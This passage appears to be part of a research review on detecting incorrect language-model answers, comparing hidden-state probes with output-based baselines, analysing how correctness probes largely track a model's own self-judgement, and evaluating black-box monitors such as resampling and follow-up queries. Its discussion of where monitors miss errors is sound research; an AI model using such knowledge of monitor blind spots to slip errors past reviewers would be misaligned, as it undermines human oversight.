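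When answers were first labelled by looking for expected keywords, the visible features had an AUC of 0.870 on logical structures outside the training data, and the probe had 0.856. The difference grew with more careful labels from two strong language models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features reached 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. Combining the two did not improve prediction. Even before the model started its answer, a classifier using four measures of the problem's difficulty did better than every probe.

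The visible features worked so well because the models often wrote fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are unusually easy failures to see. Only 5.5 per cent of the answers were correct under the strict grading. Ten measures of format would do much worse at telling *Sunset Boulevard* from the title of another musical. The experiment shows that a probe can succeed because of the answer's appearance, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

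Answer length has a similar effect in more ordinary tests. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares methods that detect wrong answers without labelled training data, using three question sets and two models. One method, EigenScore, measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. Its average AUC was 0.747 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.694 for Mistral 7B. Using the average length of the ten answers as the predictor gave AUCs of 0.721 and 0.713. Semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups, did better than both (0.773 and 0.732) and uses no hidden states.

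The way researchers label answers can make such detectors look better than they are. A common shortcut is ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, in the same order. It penalises extra words, so in one test every answer of more than 100 tokens fell below the usual cut-off and counted as wrong, even if it contained the right fact. EigenScore also tracks length closely, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 for the two models. On Mistral's answers to real search queries, EigenScore's AUC was 0.873 with ROUGE labels but 0.669 when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Much of its apparent success came from the detector and the labels both being sensitive to length.

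How much a response's length reveals depends on the task. In the RAGTruth responses that Rathmayr and colleagues studied, length alone had an AUC of 0.712 for question answering, but only 0.515 for summaries and 0.482 for descriptions of data. An AUC calculated across all tasks can therefore hide a strong length cue in one of them.

### Reasoning in a looped model

The comparison is harder when the model has not yet stated an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* examines a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. In an early version of its logic test, the probe read everything up to the line reserved for the final answer. An audit found that 56 per cent of the usable responses stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could partly have been reading an answer visible to any reader.

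The later test avoided this by stopping after 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer. In that test, the probe beat a word-frequency classifier but only matched a small language model fine-tuned on the same text.

On a new set of 1,164 questions, the gain from adding hidden states depended strongly on the baseline. A baseline using only the probabilities of the 48 tokens had an AUC of 0.530, and adding hidden states raised it by 0.153. When the baseline also included facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, its AUC was 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 for hidden states alone. Adding hidden states to this baseline raised the AUC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with a margin of error that included zero.

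This baseline included which option was correct, because the hidden states also contained that information. A monitor wouldn't have it for a new question, so the result is little evidence of how useful the probe would be in practice. It does show that the larger gain came mostly from leaving the question out of the comparison.

The early probe adds little once the model has finished answering. The researcher sampled four answers to each question and built a baseline from their agreement, length and token probabilities, and from features of the question. Adding the probe to this baseline made no measurable difference to the error rate at a given level of coverage, on either the logic questions or grade-school mathematics. The probe's advantage is that it can give a warning before the four answers are complete.

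### Computer programs from diffusion models

Programs are a useful test because researchers can check them by running them. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a masked sequence and fill in or revise many positions over repeated steps instead of writing one token at a time. The probe was the difference between the average hidden states of programs that passed their tests and those that failed. The researchers ranked programs only against others written for the same problem, so the problem's difficulty couldn't determine the ranking.

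For DiffuCoder, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, the probe had an AUC of 0.842. A score based on the spread of the model's token probabilities had an AUC of 0.838, and one based on the probability of the program's tokens when the program was hidden had an AUC of 0.798. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a standard left-to-right model, the probe's AUC was 0.677, below the 0.703 for the probability of the finished program.

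These small differences can't establish which method is better. The DiffuCoder comparison used 95 programs for 19 problems, and the Qwen comparison used 448 programs for 56 problems. Miglani and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. They also chose the best layer using the same programs they used to report the AUC. This favours the probe, so its lack of a consistent lead counts against it somewhat more than it would if the layer had been chosen on separate programs.

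The probes responded to more than coding style. Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and compared versions that passed the tests with versions that failed. DiffuCoder's probe distinguished passing from failing versions with AUCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two sets of problems. So a signal can reflect real errors in a program and still add little to the model's output probabilities.

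### What a claim of hidden information must beat

The right baseline depends on the claim. If researchers claim that a model represents something it doesn't put in its answer, they need to compare the probe with the output probabilities, fitting a threshold to those probabilities if they compare accuracies. If they claim that hidden states improve error detection, the baseline should include everything else the detector could use: the question's subject, form and difficulty, the answer's length and format, the full text as read by a capable model, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers when there is enough compute to generate them.

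Hidden states can look more useful when the baseline leaves out a source of information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* reports a gain of 0.060 from hidden states for Llama on multiple-choice questions, over a baseline that included the text of the chosen option but not the rest of Llama's response. Llama usually explained its choice, and adding the explanation to the baseline reduced the gain to 0.039. About a third of the hidden states' apparent contribution was therefore already available in the response.

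A probe's AUC alone is a poor guide to how much the probe adds to a combined detector. In the same paper's test of whether Qwen2.5-7B had invented an identifier, a better way of extracting hidden states raised the probe's AUC from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding the probe to the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

Probes also have an advantage over baselines such as P(True) and the average token probability because they have thousands of weights fitted to labelled answers, while these baselines usually have none. For a fairer comparison, researchers can train a classifier on several output measures with the same labels and test it on the same new questions. Orgad and colleagues' large gaps on mathematics and WinoBias might survive that comparison, and the gain of 0.039 for Llama suggests that some gaps do. Any remaining gap would reflect information missing from the target's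 output. To show that this information is private to the target, researchers would also have to show that a probe on a comparable observer reading the same text misses it.

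## Whether probes read correctness or the model's own judgement

A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting the model's own judgement of its answer. Models tend to endorse their correct answers and reject some of their wrong ones, so correctness and self-judgement usually agree, and a high AUC doesn't show which of them the probe detects. They differ only when the model misjudges its answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) builds a test from those cases.

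### Four kinds of answer

After a model has answered, Lu asks it in a separate turn whether it believes the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A probability of at least 0.7 for "Yes" counts as endorsement and one of at most 0.3 as rejection. Lu discards anything in between. Crossing the verdict with the actual grade gives four types:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
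|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

For example, a model that calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 has produced a type C answer.

To tell whether a probe follows correctness or self-judgement, Lu calculates AUCs on types B and C alone, which together form the conflict set. A probe that follows correctness should score B above C, and one that follows self-judgement should do the reverse. Types A and D are left out because both kinds of probe should score A above D. Every answer in the conflict set has opposite labels for correctness and self-judgement, so an AUC of 0.3 for one is an AUC of 0.7 for the other.

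The hidden states come from the last token of the answer, before the model processes the question about its belief. If they predict the verdict, they already contained information about it before the question was asked.

### Splitting a correctness direction in two

Write μ_A for the average hidden state of type A answers, and so on. Lu's mixed direction runs from the answers that are wrong and rejected to those that are correct and endorsed:

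W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

It is the sum of two components:

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_meta, the self-judgement direction, compares endorsed with rejected answers, separately for correct and wrong answers, and averages the two differences. W_truth, the correctness direction, compares correct with wrong answers, separately for endorsed and rejected ones.

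Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, the first depending only on correctness and the second only on self-judgement. If the averages were A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2), then W_truth would be (2, 0), W_meta (0, 4) and W_mix (2, 4). The dot products of the averages with W_mix would be 10 for A, 6 for C, −6 for B and −10 for D. The wrong answers that the model endorses (C) would score higher than the correct ones it rejects (B), because self-judgement has the larger effect on the hidden state.

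The overall AUC would barely show this. If there were 40 answers each of types A and D and 10 each of types B and C, the mixed direction would correctly order 2,400 of the 2,500 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, an AUC of 0.96. But a reviewer who checked the 50 lowest-scoring answers would find 40 of the 50 errors and miss ten, all endorsed by the model.

### Mathematics and film actors

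Lu tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The mathematics set started with 16,700 problems. Lu removed those that a small Qwen model solved in all eight attempts and those that drew the longest solutions, which left 5,549. The factual set had 17,856 records, each with a question about who played a particular character in a film.

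Each model answered every question eight times, with random sampling. Lu kept questions that had at least one correct and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and kept the pair only if the model gave a confident verdict on both. Between 362 and 2,780 pairs remained for each model and subject.

Lu learned the directions on one subject, applied them unchanged to the other's conflict set, and averaged the AUCs over layers between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. The table's last column is for a simple correctness probe trained without self-judgement labels, the difference of averages that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used.

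| Model | Learned on, tested on | W_meta, AUC for self-judgement | W_truth, AUC for correctness | Simple correctness probe, AUC for ranking C above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films, mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films, mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
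| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics, films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films, mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics, films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films, mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

In all eight transfers, the simple correctness probe ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The self-judgement direction still tracked the model's judgement in all eight, while the correctness direction did worse than chance in every one. Adjusting for answer length and probability did not remove this difference. The difference also appeared when Lu applied the two directions to MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, although there Lu inserted the candidate answers instead of letting the models write their own.

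On new questions from the subject it was learned on, W_truth scored below chance in seven of eight cases, with AUCs of 0.219 to 0.483. In most cases, then, there was no working correctness direction to transfer, although Lu describes the result as a difference in how well the two directions transfer. The exception was Llama's mathematics direction, which had an AUC of 0.693 on new mathematics questions and 0.222 on films. It is the only one that clearly failed because of the change of subject.

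### What a reversed ranking means

The correctness direction can have an AUC below 0.5 on the conflict set even if it contains information about correctness. Similarly, an observer's useful feature had an AUC of zero on the disagreement subset. The conflict set contains only answers that the model misjudged, so a probe that relies on the same imperfect evidence as the model's verdict, such as how familiar the answer seems, will tend to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

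The two directions can also overlap. In the two-number example, correctness could affect both numbers, making the averages A = (1, 4), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −4). W_truth is then (2, 2), which gives scores of 10, −2, 2 and −10. C outranks B, but correct answers still score higher than wrong ones, both among the answers the model endorsed and among those it rejected.

Lu's own figures are consistent with this. A further analysis compared answers of all four types to the same question and estimated the effects of correctness and self-judgement separately. Along the transferred W_truth, correct answers scored higher on average than wrong ones with the same verdict in all eight transfers, but endorsement raised the score about two to four times as much as correctness did. One possible reason is that Lu treats the verdict as a yes-or-no label. If a model endorses its correct answers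 with a probability of 0.99 and its wrong ones with 0.8, the comparison between types A and C still includes a difference in confidence, and W_truth will reflect that difference.

Self-judgement often depended more on the question than on the answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same verdict on the correct and the wrong answer in 76 per cent of the mathematics pairs, usually "Yes" for both. Across the eight combinations of model and subject, the share ranged from 46 to 86 per cent. Most type C answers therefore come from questions where the model's verdict was "Yes" for both answers, and most type B answers from questions where it was "No" for both. A direction could rank C above B by tracking how easy the question looks, which is a public feature. This can't be the whole explanation, because self-judgement also had the larger effect when answers to the same question were compared.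 But part of what Lu calls self-judgement may be available to any model that reads the question.

Lu's pairs cover between 3 and 43 per cent of the original questions and exclude hesitant verdicts, so they don't show how often models misjudge their answers in ordinary use. The sample also excludes every question that a model got wrong all eight times, and those questions probably include its most persistent errors. Lu tested only differences between averages, so a probe with more flexible weights might find a correctness signal that these directions miss.

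### The verdict is present before the model is asked

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked directly for the self-judgement signal. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked it to verify the answer with "Y" or "N". It responded "Y" to 98 per cent of its correct answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones.

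A probe trained on the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the instruction to verify, predicted the model's verdict with an AUC of 0.986. On wrong answers alone, the probe's AUC was 0.958, while the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer together reached only 0.715. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the margin between "Y" and "N", but at 0.46 with whether the answer was correct.

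Comparing the two correlations is unfair because the probe was trained on verdicts. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had Gemma 4 31B answer multiple-choice trivia questions and later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Separate probes, trained on the hidden state just after the answer, predicted this decision with an AUC of about 0.94 but correctness with an AUC of only about 0.66. Three measures of the model's confidence, combined, predicted correctness about as well as the correctness probe did. On these questions, then, the correctness probe provided little information beyond what the model's confidence already gave.

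The model also appears to use the self-judgement signal, unlike some correctness directions that researchers have tried to steer with. When Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer in the verification prompt, Gemma lost almost all of its ability to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in one layer brought back about three quarters of that ability.

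The signal transferred unevenly between tasks. The second task was language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kumaran and colleagues analysed only the "neither" trials, because Gemma endorsed nearly all of its answers in the other two categories. A verdict probe trained on language inference predicted verdicts on trivia with an AUC of 0.934. On language inference, a probe trained on trivia reached only 0.587, compared with 0.868 for one trained on language inference itself. Lu's self-judgement direction was similarly uneven, with AUCs from 0.572 to 0.928. Neither experiment supports a single direction that works equally well everywhere.

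Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma's hidden state contains information missing from its verdict. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the hidden state predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUC 0.614), while the model's stated confidence and verdict margin were close to chance. This signal did not transfer reliably between the two tasks, with AUCs of 0.547 and 0.477 for the wrong answers that the model changed.

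### Evidence for a separate correctness signal

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Lu's. They trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction). They infer that the model represents its accuracy separately from the confidence it reports.

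They measured accuracy per question, though, and took the hidden states from before the answer. The accuracy probe may therefore have learned how difficult questions are, which would not help it tell a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question. Perpendicular weights are also weak evidence of separate information, because two probes can use different numbers in a hidden state and still produce correlated scores. The relationship between the two directions evidently depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar compared differences between averages, as Lu did, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply.

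Their results on transfer agree better with Lu's. They learned a direction for stated confidence from mathematics problems alone and added it to the models' activations on other subjects. On trivia, this moved Llama's average stated confidence from 6 per cent at the strongest negative setting to 76.5 per cent at the strongest positive one, while Qwen's ranged only from 53 to 64 per cent.

### Confident errors

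If a correctness probe mostly follows the model's own judgement, a monitor built on it will tend to miss errors that the model endorses. To catch them, the monitor must separate wrong answers that the model endorses (type C) from correct ones that it endorses (type A). Lu's conflict set doesn't include this comparison, but Lu's analysis of all four types suggests that the separation is hard after a change of subject. Its estimates imply that, among endorsed answers to the same question, the correct one scored only about 0.03 to 0.5 standard deviations higher than the wrong one along the transferred W_truth.

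Probes trained on the task itself can do better. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on FinQA, a set of calculation questions about company filings. Wang called an answer confident if eight further attempts all gave the same result, and 15 to 23 per cent of these answers were wrong. Among the confident answers, probes on the models' hidden states had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.77. The best of the output signals, which included the model's own true-or-false verdict, reached 0.55 to 0.62. A classifier that combined these signals and was trained on the same labels as the probes did little better, at 0.54 to 0.65.

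This is good evidence that a correctness probe can reflect more than the model's own verdict. The two experiments cover different errors, so this result doesn't contradict Lu. Wang's confident errors are on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and Lu's sampling excludes those questions. Wang also defined confidence by agreement between attempts, and a model can repeat an answer that it would reject if asked to judge it.

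Reviewers who checked the 20 per cent of all answers that the probe scored lowest would still miss most of the confident errors. They would find 26 to 40 per cent of them, compared with 7 to 25 per cent using output signals. Moving a probe between FinQA and a second set of financial questions lowered its AUC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below that of the output signals. So the extra information did not carry over even to a closely related task, which fits Lu's finding that correctness directions are fragile.

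The extra information may not be private to the model either. Probes applied before the model began its answer, when it had read only the filing and the question, had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.73 on the confident answers. Another model reading the same filing might recognise the difficult calculations just as well.

A correctness probe can become more misleading during a conversation, at least for one model. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and left it unchanged while a user asked the model to answer again. The model got 80 questions wrong both times, and on 79 of them the probe rated the second answer more likely to be correct than the first. The pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside the probe's training data, and there was some evidence of it for Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold on such questions for four other models.

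An observer model that reads the answer could catch some of the errors that the answering model endorses, provided it doesn't share them. In a test by Kumaran and colleagues on 1,929 questions, Gemma endorsed 59 per cent of its own wrong answers but only 31 per cent of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of a second reader, because Gemma's errors were all on questions it had failed, while many of GPT-4o's wrong answers were on questions that Gemma could answer. A probe on an observer may also follow the observer's judgement, and would then miss the errors that both models endorse.

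### Confidence as the source of a self-probe's advantage

Lu's results suggest an explanation for the small premium gap on factual questions. A self-probe can read the target's confidence directly, whereas an external probe has to estimate it from the text. The self-probe could therefore predict correctness better even if the target's hidden states contained nothing about correctness beyond that confidence. This is an inference, because Lu trained no probes on observer models and so did not measure this advantage.

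Some results from hidden states taken before the answer, where Ashuach and colleagues took theirs, suggest the same thing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that hidden states at the last token before the answer predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.59, while a calibrated measure of the model's confidence reached 0.62. A probe that predicts correctness no better than the model's confidence does may well be reading that confidence.

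The results in mathematics fit this explanation less well. Lu found a self-judgement signal in mathematics as well as in factual recall, but Ashuach and colleagues found that self-probes had no advantage over external probes there. Timing could explain the difference, because Lu took hidden states from the end of a worked solution and Ashuach and colleagues took them from the end of the problem. Before a model starts working on a problem, its confidence may depend mostly on how difficult the problem looks, which an observer can also assess.

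If the explanation is right, the target's confidence would still count as privileged knowledge wherever observers can't recover it. But the gap between the probes would no longer be evidence that the target represents correctness separately from its own judgement. Researchers could test this by training a self-probe and an external probe on the same factual questions, then giving both probes the target's self-judgement as an extra input. If the external probe then matched the self-probe, the self-probe's advantage would have come from access to the target's confidence.

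## Monitoring a model available only through an API

Suppose an organisation sends factual and mathematical questions to a closed model through an API (application programming interface) and wants to flag doubtful answers for a person to check. The provider doesn't share the model's hidden states, so the organisation can't train a self-probe. It can run an open observer model on the answers, and it can also learn a good deal by questioning the target model again.

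### What the provider returns

Every language model API returns the text of the answer. For a reasoning model, it may also return the written reasoning or a summary of it. A summary is less useful than the full reasoning for checking mathematics because it can leave out the line that contains the error.

Some APIs also return output probabilities, but usually only for the few most probable tokens at each position. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) obtained the top five for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and cites Google's Gemini as a model whose API didn't return probabilities. Access to probabilities can differ between models from the same provider, and the provider can withdraw it. A monitor that needs only text is therefore safer if it has to keep working when the model is replaced.

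### Asking the same question again

The simplest check is to ask the target model the same question several times, with random sampling, and see whether the answers agree. A model that has learned which musical opened on 10 December 1993 will tend to repeat the title, while one that is guessing will tend to give different titles.

A comparison of the exact wording would count "Sunset Boulevard" and "It was Sunset Boulevard" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by first grouping the answers that mean the same thing. A second model usually does the grouping, and puts two answers together if each implies the other. The score is

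H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers that fall in each group. If seven of ten answers are *Sunset Boulevard*, two are *Aspects of Love* and one is *Evita*, H is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Some versions weight each answer by its output probability, but counting answers works with text alone.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with other detectors on the same answers, using five extra samples per question. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.715 for Qwen3-8B and 0.791 for Llama 3.2 3B. Lexical similarity, which compares only the wording of the samples, did slightly better (0.729 and 0.825). Trivia answers are only a few words long, so grouping them by meaning, as semantic entropy does, may add little. The best text-only method for both models (0.836 and 0.845)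 was a version of SelfCheckGPT in which a natural language inference model judges whether the extra answers support or contradict the original one.

In mathematics, semantic entropy predicted correctness barely better than chance for the two Llama models that Li and colleagues tested. Its AUCs were 0.52 and 0.51, averaged over two sets of school problems, while SelfCheckGPT reached 0.77 and 0.81 on the same answers. Semantic entropy probably did poorly because the samples were full worked solutions. Two solutions that reach the same result by different steps may not imply each other, and the method would then count them as different answers.

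The organisation can avoid this problem by extracting the final results and comparing only those. If the target solves 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and gets x = 9 once and x = 17 in four further attempts, the disagreement is easy to see. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the most common answer among twelve solutions was right more often than a randomly chosen one, which suggests that agreement on the final result helps predict whether it is correct.

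No amount of resampling will catch an error that the model makes every time, and Wang's tests on company filings included many such errors.

### Follow-up questions as measurements

Sam and colleagues' method, which they call QueRE, asks the target about its answer instead of asking for the answer again. The organisation sends back the question and the answer, followed by a yes-or-no question such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" or "Are you able to explain your answer?" It repeats this with about fifty different follow-ups and records the probability of "yes" for each:

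z_j = P(yes | question, answer, follow-up j)

Sam and colleagues train a linear classifier on graded answers to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The classifier's inputs include the model's confidence before and after it is shown its own answer and, for questions with fixed options, the probability of each option.

The target's replies don't have to be accurate for the classifier to work. If the probability of "yes" to "Are your responses free from bias?" is slightly lower after wrong answers, the classifier can use that difference, whatever its cause. Even unrelated text worked in place of the follow-up questions, though generally less well.

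The table gives AUCs on GSM8K and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. "One follow-up" is the model's confidence after it sees its answer. "Repeated answers" measures agreement among ten sampled answers without grouping them by meaning.

| Target and questions | Fifty follow-ups | One follow-up | Semantic entropy | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
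| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.948 | 0.850 | 0.633 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3 70B, Natural Questions | 0.953 | 0.798 | 0.666 | 0.629 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.669 | 0.706 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.696 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.453 | 0.750 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 0.732 | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.501 |

Sam and colleagues emphasise that the method can beat a probe on the target's hidden states. On Natural Questions, that probe reached only 0.65 and 0.71 for the two Llama models. But the organisation in this example is using a closed model, and for the two closed models the classifier did no better on factual questions than a single follow-up, and slightly worse than semantic entropy. It was clearly useful for GPT-4o-mini's mathematics, where all the other methods were near chance.

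It isn't clear why the Llama results are so much higher, but grading may have contributed. The gap between the Llama and GPT models was almost as large on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set where an answer had to match the reference exactly. A model that sometimes adds a few words to a correct answer would be marked wrong on those questions, and the follow-ups might be detecting the form of the answer instead of its truth. That would also explain why the Llama models' confidence was uninformative before they saw their answers (AUCs of 0.51 to 0.56 on both sets) and much more informative afterwards.

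If the API returns no probabilities, the organisation can ask the same follow-up question several times and use the share of "yes" replies as an estimate. When the true probability is 0.8, an estimate from ten replies is typically off by about 0.13. In a test with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, using samples instead of probabilities lowered the AUC by less than 0.02, but the AUC with the real probabilities was only 0.589, so a loss of 0.02 would be more than a fifth of its margin above the chance level of 0.5.

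Sampling also multiplies the cost, since ten replies to each of fifty follow-ups is 500 short requests per answer. Sam and colleagues prove that the classifier's weights approach the best possible ones at a rate of

1/√n + √n/k

where n is the number of graded answers and k the number of replies per follow-up. The second term shrinks only if k grows faster than √n, so an organisation that grades more answers should also sample more replies. Using fewer follow-ups is an easier way to save money. With five to ten of them, the AUC for Llama 3 8B on SQuAD was already about 0.90, compared with 0.949 for all fifty.

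### Following the text from token to token

Asking the model again takes time and money. In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, Wilson and Akrout (2026) propose a method that needs only the original answer. An embedding model turns each token of the answer into a vector, and the method treats the sequence of vectors as the path of a moving point. They assume that the point moves differently for factual and false text.

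They first reduce each vector to its 500 most important directions and add products of some of the resulting numbers, which lets a linear model capture some curved motion. They then fit two matrices. A_c predicts each token's vector from the previous one in factual text, and A_h does the same for false text. For a new answer, they compare how badly the two matrices predict its path:

ΔE = √(sum of squared errors of A_h) − √(sum of squared errors of A_c)

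A low ΔE means the "false" matrix predicted the path relatively well, and the method flags the answer if ΔE falls below a threshold.

Suppose each vector is a single number, and each number is typically 0.9 times the previous one in factual text and 0.5 times the previous one in false text. For an answer with the numbers 10, 8.8 and 8.0, the prediction errors are 0.2 and 0.08 under the rule for factual text, and 3.8 and 3.6 under the rule for false text. ΔE is then 5.23 − 0.22, or about 5.0, so the method accepts the answer.

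On summaries from HaluEval, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on factual and false text) ranged from 80 to 99 per cent, depending on the embedding model. ChatGPT generated the false summaries, while Wilson and Akrout used reference summaries as the factual examples, so the method may have learned to distinguish the two sources of writing. On biographies with naturally occurring errors, balanced accuracy was only 65 to 69 per cent.

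Accuracy was 64 to 68 per cent on FELM, which covers mathematics, science, reasoning, world knowledge and writing. GPT-4, used as a judge, reached 67 per cent on the same benchmark. Only 20 of the 100 test items were mathematical, and Wilson and Akrout give no separate result for them. They chose each threshold to maximise the score they report, which somewhat inflates all these accuracies.

The method suits the organisation's questions poorly for two further reasons. First, short answers such as "Sunset Boulevard" contain few steps to compare. On HaluEval, the smallest embedding model's balanced accuracy was 80 per cent across all lengths and 92.5 per cent for texts of at least 150 tokens. Second, the score depends on the answer's text and not on the question, so "x = 17" would get the same score whether or not it solved the equation.

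### How much more access would help

Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with four open models as targets and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They couldn't include closed models because some detectors need hidden states. The table shows the AUC of the best detector at each level of access. "Questions" is the average over eight datasets, including trivia, multiple-choice science and reading comprehension. "Maths" is the average over GSM8K and SVAMP, a set of simple word problems.

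| Target | Questions: text | Questions: probabilities | Questions: hidden states | Maths: text | Maths: probabilities | Maths: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.758 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.626 | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.701 | 0.773 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.644 | 0.739 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

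The best AUC for question answering was 0.04 to 0.07 higher with hidden states than with anything an API could return. In mathematics, the difference was between −0.02 and +0.03. This resembles the contrast between facts and mathematics in Ashuach and colleagues' tests, but supports it only weakly, because the comparison mixes the effect of access with the effect of training.

The best hidden-state detectors for question answering were all trained on graded answers, while the detectors that used text or probabilities were not trained. EigenScore, which uses hidden states but no grades, had an AUC of 0.62 on questions for Llama 3.1 8B, well below the 0.737 from text alone. A classifier trained on the same grades to combine several text and probability scores might close much of the gap with the best hidden-state detectors.

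Some of the test sets were also very small. An AUC is a share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one wrong answer, so readers can roughly estimate the number of pairs from the reported values. On SVAMP, all the AUCs for Qwen3-8B are multiples of 1/804, which is consistent with a test set that has at most twelve answers of the rarer kind, presumably wrong ones. The mathematics results for this model therefore depend heavily on the scores of a few answers.

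TriviaQA is the question set closest to the factual half of the organisation's job. The best AUCs for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA were 0.836 with text, 0.781 with probabilities and 0.895 with hidden states. So agreement between samples, which any API user can measure, predicted correctness better than the model's own probabilities. The model's stated confidence did much worse, with an AUC of 0.577 on TriviaQA and exactly 0.500 on GSM8K, the value it would have if the model gave every answer the same confidence.

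### How many of the flags are right

An AUC doesn't tell the organisation how much work its reviewers will have, because that also depends on how often the target is wrong. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, s the share of wrong answers that the detector flags and f the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = e·s / (e·s + (1 − e)·f)

Take a detector that catches 80 per cent of errors and flags 20 per cent of correct answers, and run it on 1,000 answers.

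| Wrong answers | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 320 | 120 | 73% | 14% |

Every row uses the same detector, but as the target's error rate rises, the flags become more accurate and the unflagged answers become riskier to rely on. When the target is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms. When it is wrong on 40 per cent, most flags are right, but one in seven unflagged answers is wrong.

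A detector that flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of correct ones is better than most of those above. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, it has an AUC of about 0.88. Under the same assumption, an organisation using a detector with an AUC of 0.75 would have to flag about 46 per cent of correct answers to catch the same share of errors. If 10 per cent of all answers were wrong, only 16 per cent of the flagged answers would be errors.

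Sam and colleagues' classifier for Llama 3 8B had almost the same AUC on yes-or-no questions (0.840) as on a multiple-choice test of common sense (0.833). Their figures imply that it caught 79 per cent of the errors on the yes-or-no questions and 77 per cent on the common-sense test. But 45 per cent of the answers it flagged on the yes-or-no questions were wrong, compared with 92 per cent on the common-sense test.

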